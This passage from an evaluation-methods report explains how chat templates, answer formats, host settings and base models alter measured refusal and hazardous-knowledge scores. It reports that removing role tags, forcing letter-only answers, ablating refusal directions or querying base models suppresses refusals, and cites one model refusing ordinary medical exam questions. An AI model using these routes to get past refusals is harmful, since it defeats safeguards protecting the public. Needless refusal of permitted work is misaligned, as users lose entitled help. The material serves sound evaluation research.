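| Full chat template | 12.18 | 11.56 | 17.69 |
| Without tokens for sequence and turn boundaries | 16.38 | 15.69 | 32.44 |
| Without role tags | 22.31 | 17.81 | 48.75 |
| Plain "Instruction" and "Response" headings | 35.44 | 17.75 | 33.94 |
| Raw query | 35.69 | 14.50 | 32.13 |

Llama complied nearly three times as often with the raw query as with the full template. Gemma's compliance rose by only three points, and some of that may be chance, since the 1,600 prompts cover just 320 behaviours. Qwen complied most often when only the role tags were missing, which shows that a partly broken template can distort a result more than having no template. The remaining tokens may still have led Qwen to treat the text as a conversation and answer it, while the tag most closely linked to refusal was gone. With the raw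 query, Qwen may sometimes have continued the text instead of answering.

A second benchmark, SORRY-Bench, showed smaller changes in the same direction. Switching from the chat template to plain headings raised compliance from 26.7% to 35.2% for Llama, from 16.0% to 19.9% for Gemma and from 36.3% to 44.9% for Qwen. All three are small models from 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current large models.

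### Compliance is not competent help

The HarmBench classifier checks whether a response is a clear and substantial example of the requested behaviour. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song et al., 2025) reproduces its instructions, which don't require the advice to work. So a model could be scored as complying with a third of all requests even if it got the technical details wrong every time. HarmBench also covers topics such as copyright, which have little to do with severe harm.

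A low compliance rate can also mislead. Budathoki and colleagues expected compliance to rise when they suppressed the refusal direction in one of the retrained Llama models, but measured compliance fell from 35% to 20%. The model had become less coherent. Nine of its 40 answers were repetitive or off-topic, up from one, and the judge counted such answers as non-compliant. If a missing template made a model's answers similarly incoherent, the model could also appear safer than it is.

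In the score formula *k*(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*), where *r* is now the refusal rate, the ablation mostly concerns *r*. But removing the template can also raise *p*, the share of answers lost to format errors. In the earlier worked example, with *k* at 60%, *r* at 50% and *p* at 10%, the score was 27%. If removing the template cuts refusals to 30% but raises format errors to 20%, the score goes up to 33.6%. If format errors rise to 50% instead, it falls to 21%. The score stays the same if they rise to about 36%.

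On a test where the model rarely refuses, reducing refusals can barely raise the score, so any extra format errors lower it. Even a correctly applied template doesn't always improve task performance. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each, with and without the template, keeping the prompt content the same. All six scored lower with the template, most of them substantially. Evaluators can't predict whether the template will raise or lower scores, so they have to measure its effect.

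### Training with one template and testing with another

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, measured task performance and refusal under the same templates. Their main model, Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, is now old, but few experiments separate the two effects so clearly. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each response to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate is the share rated 5. They then trained the model on GSM8K under each template and retested it under that template. All figures are percentages.

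| Template | GSM8K before training | Harmful rate before | GSM8K after training | Harmful rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal plain text | 15.3 | 11.8 | 33.0 | 40.1 |
| Plain text with task headings | 9.1 | 16.3 | 34.0 | 57.5 |
| Minimal chat markers | 20.3 | 2.8 | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Chat markers with task headings | 20.6 | 4.8 | 33.1 | 46.4 |
| Chat markers with a safety system prompt | 6.5 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 18.1 |

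Before training, switching from minimal chat markers to minimal plain text cut mathematics accuracy by a quarter and quadrupled the rate of harmful responses. As the mechanism predicts, the model became less capable and less likely to refuse. The safety system prompt (a message placed before the user's first turn) eliminated the worst responses but reduced accuracy on harmless arithmetic to 6.5%. An evaluator who left that prompt in place would have underestimated the model's ability even on questions it had no reason to refuse.

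Training on harmless mathematics weakened refusal under every template, but the results changed when training and testing used different templates. Lyu and colleagues trained the model with minimal chat markers, then tested it with the safety prompt added. The model kept most of its gain in mathematics (30.0%), and its harmful rate was only 1.1%. They recommend this combination to developers who want to preserve safety.

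Evaluators who imitate malicious fine-tuning have reason to test the model with the template used in training, because an attacker can choose to run it that way. A test with a different template may miss much of the effect. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model using a plain-text template with task headings, then tested it with a minimal plain-text template. It scored 6.1% on GSM8K, below the 15.3% it had scored before fine-tuning, but it scored 34.0% when tested with the training template. An evaluator who saw only the 6.1% result would have concluded that the training had failed.

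Even small prompt changes outside the official template can affect safety scores. Cho and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding correct mathematics answers, then tested it on harmful prompts in a bare layout with only user and assistant labels. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the assistant label changed the harmfulness scores, and they conclude that safety comparisons between models need a consistent template. Their main safety tests included this phrase but none of the model's special tokens. Those tests can compare a model before and after training, but they are weaker evidence of how the model behaves in its normal chat format.

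### Settings in evaluation software

An evaluator can omit the chat template by accident. lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks, applies no chat template by default, according to its *Entry Points* page. The program prints a warning if the model's name contains "inst" or "chat". Names such as "gemma-2-2b-it" and "gpt-oss-120b" contain neither, so anyone who forgets the setting for those models gets no warning.

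With the chat template on, lm-evaluation-harness also has to place the worked examples in the conversation. Its *Chat Templates* guide describes the usual arrangement, which puts each example's question in a user turn and its answer in an assistant turn. The alternative puts all the examples in one user turn. The program's main function defaults to separate turns and its lower-level function to a single turn, so two teams can use the same software and send different prompts. Separate turns make it look as if the assistant has already answered similar questions, which could affect whether the model refuses as well as how it formats its answer.

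A chat template can also make option-probability scoring unreliable. Verma (2026) warns in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that the scoring method for a multiple-choice test can interact with the model's template and tokenizer. For instance, if a tuned model tends to begin its turn with a phrase or with reasoning, the probabilities of A to D at that first position mean very little.

One remedy is to begin the assistant's turn with words such as "The answer is:" and read the probabilities after them. The software must then continue that turn, because if it opened a second one, it would read the probabilities from the wrong place. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) traces how lm-evaluation-harness avoids this by suppressing the second opening marker. The harness also removes the space before the answer letter when the template is on, which matters because a letter with a space before it is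 usually a different token from the letter alone.

Templates for reasoning models add a section for the model's reasoning. Some, including Qwen3's, turn reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block, which signals that the reasoning is over. If the software omits the empty block, the model may start reasoning when the evaluator has allowed room only for a short answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and the answer was zero tokens long, and accuracy was 8.4%. With reasoning off, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 51.6% to 93.2%.

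### Hosts that serve the wrong template

Evaluators often rent access to an open model from a hosting company, which applies the template for them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents how this can go wrong. The post describes a test of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, which is open-source software for running models. The test used about 4,000 requests, many of which called for the model to use a tool. Kimi K2 produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

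The main fault was a missing marker at the start of the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes on only settings that a model's template function lists by name. Kimi's function accepted the setting that adds the marker but did not list it, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. The software also inserted a fragment of computer code into the prompt if an earlier message was empty, and the program that read the output discarded valid tool calls with slightly unusual labels.

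Fixes to the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some of them to tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's service prevents those calls with an extra component that restricts the output to the tools in the request. The same weights can therefore perform worse elsewhere than on the developer's own service, even with a correct template.

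OpenAI (2025) warns that its open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, won't work correctly without Harmony, a format that separates reasoning, tool calls and final answers into channels. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) first measured 42% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Its program was misreading some Harmony output, and each corrupted tool call went back to the model as a false record of its own action. Fixing this raised the score to 64.6%, slightly above the 62.4% in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A similar fault in a cyberattack evaluation could lower a model's score by a third.

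*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) points to a larger gap. On a public SWE-bench leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b scored 26%. Mavrin built a program that uses Harmony directly and tested the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which scored 60.4%, close to its published 60.7%. The program also supplied tools that the model appeared to know from training. In the leaderboard logs, the larger model had called one such tool, for editing files, 860 times although nobody had defined it. Mavrin changed the format and the tools together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The model used the tools reliably when Mavrin defined them in the system message, but not in the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation advises putting them.

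Other settings can also cause differences between hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported results for gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition at high reasoning effort. Most hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which specialises in compressed models, scored 36.7%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure's older version of vLLM had ignored the effort setting and run every request at medium. Azure's score rose to 93.3% after the fix. The explanation fits the model card, which gives 80.0% for medium effort on the same competition without tools. Harmony carries the effort setting in the system message, so the model in effect received a different prompt from the one Azure's customers had asked for.

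When a model is offered as a service, the host's choices affect what users get. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through an API than in the corresponding chatbot. Changing the system prompt, sampling and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap. An evaluator who wants to know what the public can get from a chatbot should test the chatbot itself.

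### How to find a template fault

The most direct check is to read exactly what reached the model. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* page recommends printing the first few prompts and confirming that the model's files contain the right template. Its *CLI Reference* explains that the program can also save every input and output. For subtle faults, vLLM's post recommends also inspecting the token IDs, since two prompts can look identical but contain different tokens.

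If the prompt looks right but the results don't, the evaluator can build the full prompt separately and send it to the model as plain text. The vLLM post describes finding the main Kimi fault this way. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM was applying the template.

The reasons responses ended can also help reveal a faulty set-up. In the Kimi test, 2,679 responses ended as ordinary replies on Moonshot's service, compared with 3,705 on the faulty set-up. The faulty set-up had more because many responses that should have ended in a tool call never made one. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* automates this comparison by replaying Moonshot's prompts on another host. If a large share of responses hit the length limit, there may be a problem with the reasoning block or the limit itself.

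Evaluators can also rerun a harmless benchmark for which the developer has published a score. For gpt-oss, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) suggests starting with a short tool-calling test. A sound host should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on both the share of tasks completed at least once in several attempts and the share completed every time. The evaluator then repeats OpenAI's published tests in mathematics and science. Moonshot's checks, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, include long mathematics problems because short tests can miss some faults. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot built it after tracing many odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token.

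Refusals may be abnormal even when the mathematics score matches, since a host could add a safety prompt that affects only harmful requests. For a dangerous capability evaluation, it helps to run a sample of the real questions with and without the full template, and to count correct answers, refusals, unreadable answers and cut-off answers separately. If unreadable answers fall sharply without the template, the software is probably applying it wrongly. If a safety-tuned model refuses far less often with the template than its developer reports for similar prompts, missing role tags are an obvious thing to look for.

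## Why do models answer multiple-choice questions when they refuse the open versions?

The way an evaluator asks for an answer may lead a safety-tuned model to answer a hazardous question, even when its chat template is correct. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two tuned models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the WMDP questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they usually refused its open version. They chose the right option about as often on those questions as on questions whose open version they never refused.

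### The same questions with and without options

To make the open versions, Epifantsev and colleagues removed the four options and reworded the 830 questions (23%) that depended on them, changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes", for example. Llama answered each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, with some randomness, and a program searched the answers for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". For the multiple-choice versions, the researchers instructed the model to output only the letter of the correct answer, and counted a refusal if its most likely first token was anything other than A, B, C or D.

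*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test and compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so it could not record a refusal. Epifantsev's team considered every token in the model's vocabulary, which allowed them to detect refusals, but they found hardly any.

The models didn't refuse most of the open questions either. Llama refused in about 10% of its open replies and Qwen in 1.3%. The main comparisons therefore use a small group of questions that Llama refused at least six times out of ten. One central test included 154 of them.

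Llama's multiple-choice accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with the number of refusals, and in several subject areas it did at least as well on the questions whose open versions it usually refused as on the others. If it had refused mainly when it didn't know the answer, its accuracy would have been lower on those questions. The researchers didn't grade the open answers, so the result shows that Llama could pick out the right answer, but not that it could have produced it without seeing the options.

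### How the letter takes over

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the hidden state. Normally only the last layer's hidden state becomes a set of token probabilities. The tuned lens is a method for estimating what the model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer:

probabilities at a layer = softmax(*W* · norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Here *h* is the hidden state at that layer. *A* and *b* are a learned correction that converts it to the form the last layer uses. The model's own rescaling step (norm) and output matrix *W* then give every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Epifantsev and colleagues trained one set of corrections for each format.

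In the multiple-choice form, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama, and between layers 22 and 25 of 36 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the open version. To track refusal in Llama, the researchers used the token "I", which began 99.5% of its refusals but only 1.7% of its other replies. The probability of this token stayed near zero at every layer in the multiple-choice form, but in the open form it rose gradually from about layer 11, and rose higher for questions that Llama usually refused.

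### Measuring the refusal direction

The tuned lens tracks tokens, so the researchers also looked for refusal in the hidden states. They computed a refusal direction for each layer by subtracting the average hidden state on prompts the model answered from the average on prompts it refused. Budathoki and colleagues had instead compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, regardless of whether the model refused them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that adding a refusal direction to a model's hidden states makes the model refuse even harmless instructions.

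Each layer gives a different candidate refusal direction, and researchers usually choose the one that most influences refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) measures that influence with a refusal score, which compares the probability that a response starts with a token typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", with the probability that it starts with any other token.

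Epifantsev and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state for each question. The clearest results in Llama came from layer 11, where questions that Llama usually refused had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and about 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts had a similarity of about 0.03, so the multiple-choice versions looked almost harmless by this measure.

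Plainly harmful requests had a much higher similarity, about 0.34. Even the open WMDP questions produced only a weak signal by comparison, perhaps because they resemble ordinary science and computing questions. The direction may also fit technical questions poorly because the researchers derived it from BeaverTails, a general safety dataset.

A single direction can also miss some kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the direction for refusals over missing information. A low similarity to one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no tendency to refuse. In Qwen, the similarities for open and multiple-choice questions were both close to zero, and only 67 questions drew refusals, so the researchers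 treat that result as suggestive.

### Testing whether the letter suppresses refusal

To test for a causal link, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that most raised the scores of the letters A to D. Attention heads are the components in each layer that move information between tokens. On questions that hadn't been used to choose the heads, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed very little.

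The heads that promote the letter therefore also help suppress the refusal token in Llama. But some of the rise in the refusal token's probability may occur only because token probabilities have to sum to 1. Weakening the letters makes every other token more likely, even if the model is no closer to refusing. The test also failed on Qwen, where removing the heads did little to suppress the letter and refusal didn't return.

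These heads can't explain the whole effect, because they are in layers 24 to 31 and similarity to the refusal direction was already low at layer 11, before the letter's probability jumped. The most likely cause of the low similarity at that layer is the instruction about how to answer.

The researchers tested this by varying the prompt while keeping the question and its four options. With no instruction about answer format, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5 on the 154 questions. Describing the item as multiple-choice left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut the refusal probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects in both the system message and the user's turn. Qwen also chose a letter only when the instruction was present.

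Adding answer options alone therefore left most of the refusal signal in place. Two evaluators could give Llama identical multiple-choice questions and record very different refusal rates because only one asked for just the letter of the answer. Both models have only 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether this holds for much larger models.

### Multiple-choice questions that models do refuse

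An older experiment fits this explanation. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six tuned models 414 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and read the models' written answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about half of the questions. Stricter instructions to answer with a letter generally reduced refusals, though not for every model. Llama-2-7B-Chat also refused every question on moral scenarios in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

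Some current models refuse multiple-choice questions too. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that refusals sharply lowered Claude Fable 5's scores on standard biomedical tests. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Fable 5 failed to answer 258 questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 all answered 215 of those correctly. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it did answer, while the other three models scored 94.3% to 96.0%. Those three refused no more than 0.4% of the questions on the text benchmarks.

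Evaluators of frontier models therefore can't assume that a multiple-choice test avoids refusals, and need to count them. Leaving refused questions out of the score only partly solves the problem, because those questions may be easier or harder than the rest. On MedQA, the refused questions were probably not unusually hard, since the other models could answer most of the questions Fable 5 missed.

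### How format changes other safety scores

Format also affects scores for traits such as bias and flattery. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in both formats. The models answered each question directly and through a simple scaffold that attempted the full question three times and combined the results. The table pools the two methods, which gave similar scores.

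| Benchmark | What counts as success | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | Correct facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | Correct academic answers | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

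The three safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher in the open format, while the MMLU score was 9.2 points lower. MMLU is the closest of these benchmarks to a hazardous-knowledge test, and all five models scored 7 to 11 points lower on it without the options. Some of this loss came from poor conversion, which left three of the 50 MMLU questions referring to options that were no longer there. Excluding those questions reduces the gap in the direct runs from 8.8 points to 6.0. We can conclude little from the small change in factual recall because that test had only ten questions.

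The two formats were also marked differently, with a program extracting the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers and a language model judging the open ones. A judge that was lenient on every benchmark would probably have raised the MMLU score too, but each benchmark had its own marking instructions, so the judge may have been lenient on some and strict on others. Gringras therefore describes the shifts as changes in measured safety and does not claim that the models became safer.

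The BBQ figure has changed considerably since the study's early results. Gringras's post about those results, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave a multiple-choice score of 83.0% and a gap of 16.2 points. The October version of the paper gives 94.3% and 4.8 points.

Format can also change which model looks safer. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored highest in the multiple-choice format (57.1%, against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 scored highest in the open format (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

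### A scaffold that changed the format

Gringras came across the format effect while studying scaffolds. The main experiment, which had preregistered hypotheses and a preregistered primary analysis, collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. Asked directly, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time. The ReAct scaffold lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, as did a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

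The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate model call, and combines the results. Gringras recorded the inputs to each call and found markers of answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. The scaffold had turned multiple-choice questions into open ones partway through, although the final step still included the options and required the model to choose one.

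Gringras then put the options back into every call and repeated the test on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the lost score for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so restoring the format may not explain all of the recovery.

Removing the options under map-reduce lowered scores, even though BBQ and TruthfulQA scores were higher in the fully open format. One possible reason is that the model still had to choose an option at the end, using fragments written without seeing the options or the full question. The average also hid large differences between models. Under map-reduce, resistance to sycophancy fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

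Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Excluding that model reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on it. None of the benchmarks measured hazardous knowledge, and the loss may be larger or smaller on tests that do. But an evaluator who runs a multiple-choice hazard test through a scaffold should read the prompts used in the scaffold's inner calls, because the answer options may be missing.

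Gringras also found that the method of detecting refusals can change an evaluation's conclusions. On the benchmark of refusals, a keyword program agreed poorly with the language-model judge (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Relying on keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Epifantsev and colleagues also used set phrases to find refusals in open answers, so their open refusal rates may contain errors. Such errors are unlikely to explain the near absence of multiple-choice refusals, which they measured from the first token.

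### Clues and lucky guesses

Multiple-choice tests are useful for measuring capability because they can reveal knowledge that a safety-tuned model would decline to explain, even when no helpful-only version is available. Li and colleagues found that two models scored about as well on WMDP's biology questions as on 122 more sensitive questions that the researchers had withheld. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge, at least when both tests use the same format.

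A high score can still overstate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Three language models that saw only the options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed randomly and independently.

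The wording of a question can also give away the answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a WMDP question about what the "max_len" setting does in a software-testing tool. The correct option is that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model that scored 52.8% on all the biology questions and 43.2% after they removed the 405 guessable ones. Even the lower figure includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, then:

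score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 43.2% gives a *k* of about 24%, while the original score gives 37%. Both estimates assume that the model either knows an answer or has no idea, but models can often rule out one or two options. The formula also depends on the number of options and the marking rule.

Removing every guessable question may overcorrect. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model can sometimes use real knowledge to work out the missing question from its options. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model may choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it has correctly worked out that the question is about recycling. BenchMarker asks the model to guess the question, and reports a shortcut only if the answer is right but the guessed question is wrong.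 O'Brien's team didn't make this distinction, so some of the 405 questions may have been fair tests of biology.

An inflated score is usually the safer error when the decision is whether to release a model, but it causes more trouble when an evaluator wants to know whether a safeguard has removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained another model on data from which they had filtered text on hazardous biology, and it still scored 39.9% on the full set. When filtered models instead rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, they scored about as well as chance, so much of the remaining multiple-choice score probably came from comparing the options.

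### From choosing an answer to carrying out a plan

Some newer tests are harder to pass by guessing. In the Virology Capabilities Test, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must identify exactly which are correct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the language model Beam a score of 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for human experts. The report's biology results also include refusal rates so readers can interpret the raw scores. But even in this format, the model assesses statements an expert has already written.

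Other tests require the model to write its own answer. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a troubleshooting test in which experts introduce a mistake into a laboratory protocol, describe the outcome, and ask short-answer questions about it. Another of its tests has 70 open questions that require rare biological expertise and are marked using a detailed scheme. Refusals and marking errors become a problem again with these formats.

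A working plan requires even more, because several steps have to be right and fit together. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a ten-step plan without error only about 35% of the time, if the errors were independent and uncorrected. Li and colleagues argue similarly that a low score on WMDP suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps.

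The person using the model also has to carry out the plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the laboratory trial in which model access had no significant effect. It notes that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, yet evaluators often treat the scores as a guide to how much a model would help a novice. Participants with and without model access rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model, perhaps because skills such as sterile technique are easier to learn by watching. Few people in either group finished the tasks, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit from model access.

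Epifantsev and colleagues recommend pairing multiple-choice scores with open-ended tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly compares each model's capability score with a separate safety score. If a model does well on multiple-choice questions but refuses the open versions, it probably has much of the relevant knowledge, and its refusals are what keep users from getting it. Refusal is a weaker protection when the model's weights are published than when the model is available only through a company's service.

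## Is a base model a better guide than a tuned one?

If a tuned model refuses open-ended hazardous questions, an evaluator can ask its base model instead. The base model should refuse less. It should also know most of what the tuned model knows, because most factual knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. Where a developer has published both sets of weights, someone planning misuse can start from either.

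*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports the assumption about knowledge. It compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two tuned versions and found that all three store facts in largely the same places. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the base model did about as well on the instruction-tuned model as a probe trained on that model, with differences from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. Copying hidden states from the base model into a tuned one almost always transferred the fact, but copying from a tuned model into the base model often failed. Tuning therefore seems to keep the base model's representations of facts and add some new ones.

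### What base models do badly

A base model may not answer the question at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and used a language model to judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. When given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six. The Llama and DeepSeek models all answered more often when a template presented the question as part of a conversation. Without a template, an evaluator would have recorded failures that didn't reflect the models' mathematical ability.

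Long agent tasks are harder still, because the model has to format a tool call correctly at every step, and developers mostly teach those formats after pretraining. If a base model formats 95% of its calls correctly and can't recover from a mistake, it would get through 50 steps only about 8% of the time, while a tuned model that formats 99.9% correctly would do so about 95% of the time. A base model's low score on a simulated network intrusion is therefore very weak evidence that it lacks the necessary cybersecurity knowledge.

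Base models also have not had reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for results such as correct answers or completed tasks. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting improvement is new skill and how much is existing skill that the model uses more reliably.

### How to test a base model

The usual method is few-shot prompting. Another is to phrase the question as unfinished text, such as "The largest planet in the Solar System is", so that the answer is the natural continuation.

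For multiple-choice tests, evaluators can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. The *Beam Model Technical Report* scored the chemistry part of WMDP this way, without worked examples, and reported accuracies from 58.6% to 78.2% across the models it compared. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which describes software for testing open models, also compares only the probabilities of A to D, to keep refusals out of the score.

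Option probabilities are convenient for comparing base and tuned models because the same procedure works for both, but the probabilities may not be equally trustworthy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 base and 26 tuned models and found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the tuned ones. Poor calibration doesn't by itself change which option has the highest probability, but it matters if an evaluator averages probabilities over several layouts or reads them as a measure of confidence.

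The choice of prompt can greatly affect a base model's score when the model has to write its answer. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen base models on five mathematics benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Conversation template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |
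| Qwen's mathematics template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

For the larger model, the question alone scored about 60% higher than the standard few-shot prompt, and one template reduced the score to zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would make the models behave like tuned ones even without a template. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that the template significantly changed the scores of the even larger Qwen2.5-32B-Base. A base model has no neutral prompt format, because the best format depends on training text that the evaluator usually can't see.

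### Separating the model from the format

Evaluators often compare a base model in plain text with a tuned model in its chat template. This changes both the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) and the format, so a difference in scores could come from either or both. Evaluators can separate the two effects with a two-by-two design, which tests both models in both formats with the same questions, worked examples, length limit and scoring.

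The numbers below are invented and describe an open-ended test of 100 questions.

| Model and format | Correct | Refused | Unreadable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 46 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Base, chat template | 30 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Tuned, plain text | 52 | 6 | 8 | 34 |
| Tuned, chat template | 38 | 34 | 2 | 26 |

The common comparison sets 46 against 38 and suggests that tuning cost the model 8 points. Yet the tuned model does better in both formats, by 6 points in plain text and by 8 in the template. The misleading gap is the sum of two effects:

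tuned in template − base in plain text = (tuned in plain text − base in plain text) + (tuned in template − tuned in plain text)

With these numbers, −8 = 6 − 14. Tuning raised the score by 6 points and the template lowered it by 14.

The template lowers the base model's score by a similar amount, 16 points, but for a different reason. The base model gives 30 more unreadable answers in the template, while the tuned model gives 28 more refusals. An evaluator who recorded only correct answers would miss this difference. If the template affected the two models' scores very differently, the apparent benefit of tuning would depend on the format, and the evaluator would need to report all four scores. A real test would also need more than 100 questions, because gaps of 6 or 8 points could easily be due to chance.

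The base model's result in the template needs careful interpretation, because the model may have seen few or no examples of the template's special tokens. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense in Gemma's chat template, so they modified the template slightly. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with Qwen's template. For a model like Gemma, plain "User" and "Assistant" labels are a useful third format, because they present a conversation without unfamiliar tokens. An evaluation can also vary whether the prompt includes worked examples, but testing every combination with and without them doubles the number of runs.

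### What paired scores show

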